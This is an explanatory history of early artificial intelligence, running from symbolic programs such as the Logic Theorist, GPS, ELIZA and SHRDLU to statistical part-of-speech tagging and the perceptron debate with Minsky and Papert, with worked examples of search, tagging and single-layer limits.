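# From symbolic AI to learning from large data: why the field changed its methods

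## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that builds programs for work that seems to need intelligence when people do it, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or following a conversation. The name dates from the mid-1950s. Within about fifteen years, researchers had programs that could prove theorems in logic or hold simple typed conversations. These programs worked through symbols, rules and facts that people had written down, and the leading laboratories kept using this approach for roughly two more decades. The field then changed its methods, and the systems that now transcribe speech, translate and write text learn most of their behaviour from large amounts of data.

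Machines that learned from examples already existed in the late 1950s, among them the first neural networks, which are models made of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Yet the leading laboratories spent about three decades on hand-written systems, and it is not obvious why the turn to data came when it did. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. That name fits today's systems, but according to *Between the Booms*, a history of the field's lean years in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. The same history also describes researchers in engineering schools who worked on pattern recognition and machine learning throughout those years, mostly outside the departments that called their work AI.

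### Symbols, rules and search

In symbolic AI, a symbol is a pattern that stands for something and that a program can store, copy and compare, such as the label NOUN in a computer's memory. The best-known definition comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built several of the earliest AI programs. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), describes symbols as physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, in a machine that can create, modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. An expression stands for an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object, or can behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon proposed, as a hypothesis open to refutation, that such a system has everything general intelligence needs and that anything intelligent will turn out on analysis to be one.

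Symbolic AI means building intelligent programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules that people can read. A rule is an instruction of the form "if this pattern is present, do that". For example, anyone who reads English can check the rule "if a word comes straight after *the*, it is not a verb". One branch, logicist AI, states knowledge as sentences of formal logic and reasons by deduction. Other branches did not use formal logic.

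Rules alone are not enough, because several usually apply at once and the program has to try one and see where it leads. Newell and Simon defined a problem as a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, the test is checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. The program therefore generates possible moves, then possible replies to each, then replies to those. The moves form a search tree, with the starting position at the root and a branch for each choice. Each path from the root to an endpoint is a complete line of play.

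The number of possibilities in a search grows exponentially as a problem gets longer or larger, which is called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a problem offers ten choices at each step and takes twenty steps to solve. Its search tree has $10^{20}$ complete paths, and a computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

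The early researchers knew this, and their remedy was heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose which possible steps towards a goal to try first. If a rule of thumb can eliminate seven of the ten choices at every step, twenty steps give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences, which the same computer could check in a few seconds. Newell and Simon held that intelligence, for any system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". But a rule of thumb can eliminate the branch that contains the solution, and somebody has to find good rules of thumb for each new kind of problem.

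### Models that learn from examples

A statistical model is a formula that gives probabilities to outcomes, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook on language processing, gives a small example using a corpus (a body of text stored for a computer to learn from or be tested on) drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*. Modal verbs such as "will" and "can" occur 13,124 times in the corpus, and a verb in its base form comes next 10,471 times. Dividing the second number by the first gives one parameter, the 0.80 probability that a base-form verb follows a modal.

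Training means setting a model's parameters from examples. Here that takes only counting and dividing, although larger models need more elaborate procedures. Testing means measuring the trained model on examples that were not used in training. The test examples must be new because a program that had simply memorised its training text would get a perfect score on that text but could not handle a new sentence. Statistical learning means setting a model's parameters from examples so that it predicts new cases well.

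### "Flies" by rules

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, illustrates the difference between the two approaches. It is harder than it sounds because many common words can take more than one label. Jurafsky and Martin report that such words are only 14 to 15 per cent of the distinct words in two standard English corpora, but make up 55 to 67 per cent of running text.

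The stock example goes back to Anthony Oettinger and Susumu Kuno of Harvard, who tried "Time flies like an arrow" on an IBM 7090 computer in 1963. According to Popik, in *Time flies like an arrow*, a newspaper story in November 1963 gave "Fruit flies like bananas" as the sentence the machine would get wrong. The usual form today is "Fruit flies like a banana". In the sentence about time, "flies" is a verb and "like" is a preposition. In the sentence about fruit, "flies" is a noun, part of the insect's name, and "like" is the verb.

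The early taggers worked in two stages. A dictionary listed the possible labels for each word, and hand-written rules then removed some of them. Consider "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", and suppose the dictionary lists "time", "fruit" and "flies" as nouns or verbs, "like" as a verb or a preposition, and every other word with one label. Each sentence then has eight possible labellings. A rule that a simple sentence has exactly one main verb cuts the eight to three. One of the three makes the sentence a command, such as an order to time flies the way an arrow would, and a second rule can discard commands when another reading is available. Two labellings remain, noun–verb–preposition and noun–noun–verb.

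The dictionary allows the same two part-of-speech patterns for "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like bananas", so any rule that looks only at parts of speech must treat the sentences alike and get one of them wrong. A rule that prefers a verb after a noun gets the first right and the second wrong, while the opposite rule gets the first wrong. One of the Harvard program's readings of the first sentence used the pattern that suits the second, and described creatures called time flies that enjoy an arrow. The writer Gilbert Burck, whose account a linguistics mailing list later discussed, saw that such readings can't simply be forbidden, because "Fruit flies like bananas" needs the same pattern.

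Resolving the ambiguity takes knowledge about the world, in this case that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks wrote in 1977 that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized the role of knowledge. If somebody adds "fruit flies" to the dictionary as the name of an insect, the program reads both sentences correctly. But the new entry produces the wrong reading of "Fruit flies through the air when a lorry hits a market stall". Fixing that takes another rule, which will have exceptions of its own.

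A tagger built at the University of Pennsylvania in 1958–59 used 14 hand-written rules. One from 1963 used 500, including a rule that allowed only three sequences of labels between an article and a verb. Its successor, TAGGIT, from 1971, had several thousand, according to *Grammatical Category Disambiguation by Statistical Optimization* (DeRose, 1988). TAGGIT correctly labelled 77 per cent of the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of English, and people labelled the rest by hand. *The LOB tagging suite* reports that when another team tried TAGGIT on a matching corpus of British English, the trial run suggested that they would need a new approach to choosing tags to do much better.

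But the rules had advantages. They needed no labelled text, and when one caused an error, a person could find it and see why. People also kept writing rules after this. A later system for English used thousands of constraints, and Jurafsky and Martin note that commercial programs that find names in text often still rely on lists and rules.

### "Flies" by counting

The crudest way to decide whether "flies" is a verb or a noun is to look at the word alone. Suppose a hand-labelled corpus has 1,000 occurrences of "flies", of which 600 are verbs and 400 are nouns. Always answering "verb" is then right 60 per cent of the time. It gives the right answer for the sentence about time and the wrong one for the sentence about fruit.

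A better method takes the neighbouring words into account, and *Statistical Methods for Ambiguity Resolution*, a teaching page from Bowdoin College, works it through for the fruit sentence. The model scores a whole sequence of tags $t_1 \ldots t_n$ for the words $w_1 \ldots w_n$ by multiplying two probabilities for each word:

$$\prod_i P(t_i \mid t_{i-1}) \times P(w_i \mid t_i)$$

For each word, the model multiplies two probabilities, the chance of this tag after the previous tag and the chance that a word with this tag is this particular word. Both come from counts in a small labelled corpus. There, a verb follows a noun 43 per cent of the time, and another noun follows 13 per cent of the time. "Flies" accounts for 7 per cent of the verbs and 2.5 per cent of the nouns, so at that word the verb reading is ahead by about nine to one. The rest of the sentence favours the reading about insects,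 since "like" is more common in this corpus as a verb than as a preposition, and prepositions seldom follow verbs. This narrows the lead but doesn't reverse it. The final scores are about 7.0 in a billion for noun–verb–preposition and 4.1 in a billion for noun–noun–verb, so the model chooses the reading in which fruit flies through the air as a banana does.

In "Time flies like an arrow", "time" and "arrow" are nouns in both competing readings, so their probabilities multiply both scores equally and cancel out. The verb reading wins again by the same 1.7 to one, this time correctly. The counting model therefore gets one sentence out of two right, just like the simple rule, because both choose between the readings by parts of speech, and the two sentences have the same ones available. Attaching probabilities to the rules of a grammar doesn't help either. In the Bowdoin page's version, the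 wrong reading wins by 12.9 to 8.1.

One could fix this by counting pairs of words instead of pairs of tags, so that "fruit flies" and "time flies" each have their own count. This requires far more parameters. DeRose lists 39,440 distinct words in the Brown Corpus, which makes about 1.6 billion possible pairs, and the corpus has only about a million words to estimate them from. Nearly every pair would have a count of zero, including many that are good English. Counting is therefore limited by the amount of text available, much as hand-written rules are limited by the number of people available to write them.

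The statistical approach still needs search. With four tags, a twenty-word sentence has about a trillion possible labellings. Because the model links each tag only to the one before it, we need to keep only the best path to each tag at each word. The Viterbi algorithm does this in about 320 small steps for the whole sentence.

Counting does very well on ordinary text, where trick sentences are rare. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving each word its most frequent tag is about 92 per cent accurate, and that the tag-sequence models reach about 97. The comparison with TAGGIT's 77 per cent is rough, because that figure came from a different corpus and a different list of tags, but 92 per cent is still striking for a method that uses no grammar. Human consistency is also usually estimated at 97 per cent, though Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, thinks that may be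 a little high, since two annotators in one early experiment disagreed on 7.2 per cent of the tags. At 97 per cent accuracy per word, a twenty-word sentence has only about a 54 per cent chance of being tagged entirely correctly if errors are independent.

The statistical tagger learned from text that people had labelled, and for the Brown Corpus, TAGGIT's hand-written rules produced the first draft of those labels.

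### Formal methods, neats and scruffies

People sometimes describe the change in AI as a move from "formal methods" to statistics, but "formal methods" has two meanings. In software engineering, it means ways of proving a program correct, such as proving that a sorting routine returns every possible list in the right order, where testing would only try some lists. In the history of AI, it means logic and other mathematically defined representations that people use to build or analyse intelligent programs. This report uses the second meaning unless it is discussing proofs about software. A statistical model can also be formal in this sense. The tagging model above is as exact as any piece of logic, and it differs from the rule-based taggers because its content came from counting instead of from people.

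Not everyone in symbolic AI was attached to formal theory. In the 1970s researchers began to talk of "neats" and "scruffies". The terms reached print through the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson, who credited them to an unnamed colleague. Grand Text Auto (2008) confirms that this was Roger Schank, who worked with Abelson on programs that interpreted stories. Abelson's *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981) describes neats as people who want things orderly and predictable, and scruffies as people who take life as it comes. In AI, neats wanted one clean formal theory, very often logic, while scruffies combined whatever worked.

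Abelson took the scruffy side and supported it with an example from anthropology. Researchers in the 1950s had found that they could describe the kinship terms of many societies precisely using a few components, such as sex and generation, and they hoped to analyse the rest of culture and language in the same way. Very little outside kinship terms and pronouns turned out to be so tidy. Abelson worried that people who start from the formalism study only what fits it.

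Abelson also acknowledged a weakness in the scruffies' own approach. The Yale programs used scripts, which are stored sequences of events for familiar situations such as a meal in a restaurant. He admitted that a prankish programmer could write a script in which the customer ate the bill and handed the food to the cashier, and that nothing in one of the programs would have ruled this out, because the constraints against it were in the researchers' heads.

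Both camps worked with symbols that people had chosen, so they do not correspond to the two sides of the later dispute between hand-written knowledge and data. In the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called the field's growing use of mathematics "the victory of the neats." By the 2021 edition they had changed their minds, because getting a large neural network to work takes a lot of trial and error.

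## What the first AI programs did, 1955–1971

In September 1955 John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proposed a summer study of "artificial intelligence", the term that became the field's name. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the study. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four researchers thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one part of this in two months.

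The Dartmouth workshop, held in the summer of 1956, was loosely organized. Only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of it, and three to eight people attended a typical day's session. The visitors included Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program learned from play, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had started on a reasoning program before the workshop.

### The Logic Theorist

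*Allen Newell*, a memorial tribute from National Academies Press, dates the idea for the Logic Theorist to December 1955 and notes that people usually treat the program as the birth of AI. Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, had to fit the program into the tiny memory of RAND's JOHNNIAC computer.

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The theorems it proved were in the propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies", where each letter stands for a whole statement.

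The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing one expression with another. If it found none, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target. Proving A would then be enough, so the program started again with A as the new target.

Theorem 2.45 is a good example. It states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false:

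$$\lnot(p \lor q) \rightarrow \lnot p$$

An earlier theorem, 2.16, states that $(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\lnot B \rightarrow \lnot A)$. Substituting $p$ for $A$ and $p \lor q$ for $B$ makes its right-hand half the target. The left-hand half, $p \rightarrow (p \lor q)$, becomes the new problem. This is theorem 2.2 with different letters, so the proof is complete.

Many other known results also match the target, and each one leads to a new problem with matches of its own. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to reduce the number of matches, for instance by skipping theorems whose overall shape differed too much from the target's. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a program that simply generated proofs one after another would need thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45, which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes.

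The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. In most of the 14 failures, it ran out of time or memory, although Newell, Shaw and Simon knew it could never prove one theorem and suspected the same of another. The program found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon's June 1956 report, contrasts the program's heuristic methods with the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing and likens them to human problem-solving.

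### Wang's systematic provers

The logician Hao Wang thought the heuristics were unnecessary. He spent the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory writing theorem provers for the IBM 704 and published the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His first program proved all the propositional theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia*, more than 200 of them, in about 37 minutes. The proofs took less than three minutes, and reading input and printing took the rest.

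Wang's method keeps two lists of statements, a left one and a right one, and tests whether the statements on the left together imply at least one on the right. Ten rules each remove one logical word. For theorem 2.45, the left list starts with "not (p or q)" and the right list with "not p". The rules for "not" remove the word and move the rest of the statement to the other list, so after two steps the left list holds p and the right list holds "p or q". Another rule splits the "or" on the right into two entries, p and q. Both lists now contain only letters, and p is in both, so the theorem holds.

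The program always removes the first logical word it meets, so it never has to choose between steps. Each step leaves fewer logical words, so the procedure has to stop. If no letter appears on both sides when it stops, the result is a counterexample. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds and theorem 2.31 took about six. The Logic Theorist had given up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes.

Wang granted that people would call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. The IBM 704 was also the faster computer, though that probably accounts for only part of a gap this size. Wang still wrote that "There is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife", and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with the knife. In his view, they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly bad algorithm. He also disliked the word "heuristic",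 which he thought often meant only a partial method with no guarantee of success.

Wang was clearly right about how to prove these theorems, but his result depended on which theorems he was proving. Some of his rules replace one line with two, so a statement with thirty logical words that trigger these rules could produce about a billion lines. The theorems in *Principia* are too short for this to matter. The next part of the book adds "all" and "some", and no procedure can settle every case in that logic. Wang was surprised to find that every such theorem in *Principia* belonged to a subclass that a fairly simple procedure can settle. His unfinished program for this subclass proved about 85 per cent of more than 150 theorems in an hour. By 1960 The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* was reporting that a newer IBM machine had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after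 Wang spent seven hours coding them.

The logician Martin Davis (2011) points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems, and that it neither checked Whitehead and Russell's own proofs nor produced proofs in their style. Another of Wang's programs made up propositions and kept the theorems that looked non-trivial. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and kept about 1,000. This disappointed Wang, because his tests for triviality had let far too many through. Deciding whether a statement was a theorem had become easy, but he had no good rule for deciding which theorems were interesting.

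### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to make the Logic Theorist's approach more general in the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957. The published version of Newell and Simon's Turing lecture describes the Logic Theorist as comparing the current state with the goal and choosing an operation to reduce the difference. GPS applied this method, called means-ends analysis, to any problem that somebody could put in the right form.

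The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how it works. Three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to have them all on peg C. A player may move only the top disc of a pile and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. Moving it to C would remove this difference, but two discs are on top of it, so the program sets a subgoal of getting those two onto peg B. The middle disc has to go to B first, but the small disc is on top of it, so the program starts by moving the small disc to C. Every step after that has a legal move, and the whole solution takes seven moves.

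The general part of GPS was a loop that found a difference, found an operation to reduce it, and made a subgoal of whatever blocked that operation. People had to supply the states, the legal moves, a list of possible differences ranked by importance, and a table showing which moves reduce which differences. This took only a few lines for the Towers of Hanoi, but nobody knew what to write for running a shop. GPS solved simple puzzles, but larger problems led to a combinatorial explosion.

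Simon nevertheless predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations", a forecast quoted in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He thought that as machines took over professional jobs, a larger share of people would work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and a smaller share as scientists and executives. At the time, his group's programs could prove short theorems and solve puzzles. By 1985 no machine was close to what he had described.

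### ELIZA

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, probably impressed the public more than any theorem prover, though it did no reasoning. It ran on a system that let many people use one computer from typewriters. The program only matched patterns, as Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*. The patterns and replies were in a separate file, called the script, and anybody could write a new one. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Such therapists tend to turn the patient's statements back into questions.

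In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and finds "perhaps", "I" and "my". In Weizenbaum's script, "my" has rank 2 and the other two have no rank, which counts as zero, so ELIZA chooses "my". During the scan, it also swaps first and second person, turning the sentence into "Perhaps you could learn to get along with your mother."

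ELIZA then matches the sentence against a list of patterns, a step called decomposition. The first pattern listed under "my" is any number of words, "your", any number of words, a word tagged FAMILY, and any number of words. "Mother" has that tag, so the sentence fits. Each pattern has a list of reassembly rules, which are templates for the reply. The first rule for this pattern is a fixed sentence, so ELIZA prints "Tell me more about your family".

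The user answers that her mother takes care of her. The keyword and pattern are the same as before, but ELIZA rotates through its reassembly rules. The second rule produces "Who else in your family" followed by whatever came after the family word. Because ELIZA has already changed "me" to "you", it replies "Who else in your family takes care of you". The reply reads as if the program had followed the conversation, but the only information it has about mothers is a tag marking "mother" as a family word.

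When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA usually prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum also had the program store a rewritten copy of the sentence in a queue whenever "my" is the top keyword. Near the end of the published conversation, the user types "Bullies", which matches no keyword. ELIZA then draws on the queue and asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made her come there. The question is startling because she had mentioned him near the beginning.

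Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because it is one of the few in which a speaker can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Because the user supplies the understanding, the program doesn't need to store any facts.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes users who wanted to be alone with it, and Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* reports that their reactions shocked him. He had written his paper partly to make ELIZA seem less magical, because he thought a program loses its magic once someone explains it in plain language. Instead he found that ELIZA showed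 "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". He saw a danger in that, because people were already basing important decisions on what computers printed.

Weizenbaum also proposed a stricter test. He argued that keeping a conversation going proves little, and that the test should be whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a program that understood would infer that he might be widowed, divorced or just confused. ELIZA can't do this because it discards nearly everything it reads. It also hides its failures to understand, whereas a useful program would have to reveal them so that the person could correct them. In a follow-up, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum took a less absolute position, arguing that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose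 of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand completely.

Weizenbaum's original aim seems to have been research. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he meant to build a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. The 1966 paper fits this account. In it, Weizenbaum suggests, for example, making ELIZA's replies gradually worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it.

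For decades almost nobody had seen the original ELIZA program. A Lisp copy spread through university networks and a short BASIC version spread among hobbyists, and people came to believe, wrongly, that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code in Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team typed in most of the code by hand, rewrote a few missing functions, tracked down a single wrong character and got the program running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. About 96 per cent of the running code matches the printout exactly.

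The restored program reproduced the published conversation except in two places. It mishandled "I'm depressed" and answered the line about the user's father with a fragment of its own script. The code in the printout was evidently a slightly different version from the one in the 1966 paper and lacked some of its features. The program also had a previously unknown bug that could crash it when the input contained a number, as in "you are 999 today".

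The most interesting find was a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum had mentioned only in passing. It explains why the program was named after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak like a duchess in *Pygmalion*. Typing a plus sign stopped the conversation and let the user add, replace or re-rank rules, then save the new script. Lane and colleagues used this mode to teach ELIZA to say hello. ELIZA could therefore improve through use, but only when a person made the changes. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version would learn something from each person who talked to it.

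### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the subject of his 1971 thesis at MIT, drew conclusions from what people typed. Users gave it commands and questions in English about blocks and pyramids that a simulated robot arm could move around a table. A screen showed the scene as a line drawing. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, SHRDLU correctly answered whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing holding it up.

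The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" is grammatically ambiguous. It could mean that the pyramid now on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box. When SHRDLU's parser had read as far as "the blue pyramid on the block", the program checked its list of objects for a blue pyramid on a block. If there wasn't one, the parser went back and tried the other reading.

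Once Winograd's program had interpreted a sentence, it could act on it. Winograd wrote each verb as a small procedure, so understanding "pick up" meant having a procedure for picking things up. If something was on top of the block, the procedure made clearing the block a subgoal, much as GPS would have done. The program also recorded each action and the goal it served, so it could answer questions about its own behaviour. This record and the list of objects helped the program work out what the word "it" referred to. When a phrase could mean two different objects, the program could report the ambiguity.

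Parsing, planning and memory could work together like this because they shared one complete description of the world.

The thesis drew so much attention that the journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave it a whole issue in 1972, and students read extracts from the dialogue for decades. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even among the blocks. He left AI to work on software design and how people use computers.

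### Small, closed worlds

SHRDLU's table was small on purpose. Minsky's students at MIT built a series of such "microworlds" to limit the combinatorial explosion. In a microworld, the programmer can write down every object, every action and every possible meaning of a word.

The other programs also depended on clearly bounded domains, though the limits came from different sources. For the Logic Theorist and Wang's work, the axioms and rules of *Principia* defined the whole domain. For GPS, a person had to set the limits of each problem before the program could start. ELIZA's users could type anything, so Weizenbaum limited the domain by giving the program the role of a character who never has to know the answer. It would have failed in a role that requires answers, such as a travel agent.

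Restricting a program to a closed domain helped less as the domain grew. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, counting only which block is on top of which. In the 1970s researchers began to analyse this sort of growth mathematically. The history *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* recounts that many problems in planning, reasoning and game playing turned out to have no known method that is fast in every case.

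Extending a program beyond its restricted domain was even harder. Many researchers expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to programs that understood English in general, but the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge later wrote that "this hope was not realized". The only facts SHRDLU needed about a block were its size, colour and position, and Winograd could supply them himself. Nobody had a similar list of the facts a program would need about mothers, boat rides or fruit flies.

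## Why learning from data lost ground in the 1960s

Learning from examples offered a possible way to avoid such lists. The best-known learning machine of the late 1950s was the perceptron, invented by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. By the end of the 1960s, the main AI laboratories had almost no interest in it.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented the perceptron to the press in July 1958. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704. The simulation classified squares as being on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like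 "a pack of happy bloodhounds" (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

The machine that Cornell then built, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Fixed wiring connected each of its 512 association units to at most 40 of the sensors, and a unit switched on if it received enough signal. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the answer. Training changed only the connections between the association units and the response units.

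A response unit adds up the evidence. If $x_i$ is 1 when association unit $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the response unit switches on when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta$$

where the $w$'s are adjustable weights and $\theta$ is a threshold, also adjustable.

Suppose a response unit should switch on for squares on the right. It has three association units with weights 2, −1 and −3, and its threshold is 0. A square on the right switches on the first and last association units. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, below the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers "left". The training rule then adds 1 to the weight of every unit that was on and lowers the threshold by 1. The weights become 3, −1 and −2, and the threshold becomes −1. The same square now gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is above −1, so the machine correctly answers "right". If the machine had wrongly answered "right", the rule would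 have subtracted 1 from those weights and raised the threshold by 1. The rule changes nothing after a correct answer.

The statistician Ronald Fisher had already compared a weighted sum with a threshold in 1936 to sort measurements into categories. Church and Liberman (2021) write in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the important novelty was the simple repeated procedure for finding the weights. If any setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training example, the procedure is guaranteed to reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, did not believe this at first but later accepted it.

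The demonstration with the squares was less impressive than it sounded. The perceptron treated two pictures as similar if they covered many of the same points on the retina, whatever their shapes. It could tell left from right because squares on the same side tended to overlap. It could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt acknowledged this, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems.

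### What one layer cannot compute

The simplest task that defeats a single layer of adjustable weights is "exclusive or", which means "one or the other but not both". Connect two inputs directly to one response unit. It should switch on when exactly one input is on, so the weights and threshold have to satisfy four conditions, one for each combination of inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neither on:}\quad & 0 \le \theta\\
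\text{only the first on:}\quad & w_1 > \theta\\
\text{only the second on:}\quad & w_2 > \theta\\
\text{both on:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least as large as $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work and training cannot find any.

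Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit therefore receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

Researchers knew all this well before the end of the decade. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" as an example and explained that networks with intermediate units could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general method for training the intermediate units. When the output is wrong, the perceptron rule corrects the weights that lead directly to it, but it doesn't show which earlier weights contributed to the error.

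### Minsky and Papert's book

The extra unit works because it receives both inputs. An association unit in the Mark I could do the same job if its fixed wiring happened to reach both. Minsky and Papert therefore asked in *Perceptrons* (1969) how much of a picture each unit must be connected to before a weighted vote among the units can recognise a given pattern. They limited each unit's connections because a unit connected to the whole picture could recognise the pattern by itself.

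Some of the results in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* were favourable. For example, units that each look at only three points can check whether a figure is convex, meaning that for any two points in it, every point on the line between them is also in it.

Parity, which means deciding whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even, is "exclusive or" extended to the whole picture. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its units looks at all the points. They also proved that no perceptron whose units each see only a small area can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

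A figure with three long parallel bars shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the two links go to different outer bars, but if they go to the same one, the other outer bar is left separate. Deciding whether the figure is connected is therefore the "exclusive or" problem again.

No unit receives input from both ends of a figure, so the perceptron's total for each figure is the sum of a left-end part, a right-end part and a part that is the same for all four figures. The totals for the two connected figures must add up to the same sum as the totals for the two disconnected ones, because each pair uses both kinds of link once at each end. But a perceptron that answered correctly would give both connected figures totals above the threshold and both disconnected figures totals at or below it, so the sums could not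 be equal.

Allowing units to take input from scattered points does not help much. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points to tell whether a figure is connected. An ordinary program can solve the problem by starting at one black point, marking its black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and checking at the end whether any black point remains unmarked.

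Minsky and Papert also criticized the guarantee that training would succeed. A machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would eventually find a correct one too, so the question was how long the perceptron would take. They showed that for some patterns this time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points in the picture, and that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest can grow just as fast.

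Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell without counting whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and the book's cover had two patterns, one connected and one not, that a reader could hardly tell apart. This was a reasonable answer if the aim was to model human vision, but it was less useful to anyone who wanted a machine that could handle such figures.

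Block also objected that Rosenblatt had always seen the single layer as a first step. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about extending the perceptron to more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem.

### Why the networks lost

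By the time the book appeared, most of the people it might have discouraged had already moved to other work. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had built networks of similar units, and Charles Rosen's group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a machine called Minos. Both groups had tried to train networks with more than one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 Widrow turned to adaptive antennas, where a single trained unit worked very well. At about the same time, the SRI group hired one of Minsky's former students, learned LISP, the programming language he used, and started work on a mobile robot that planned with symbols.

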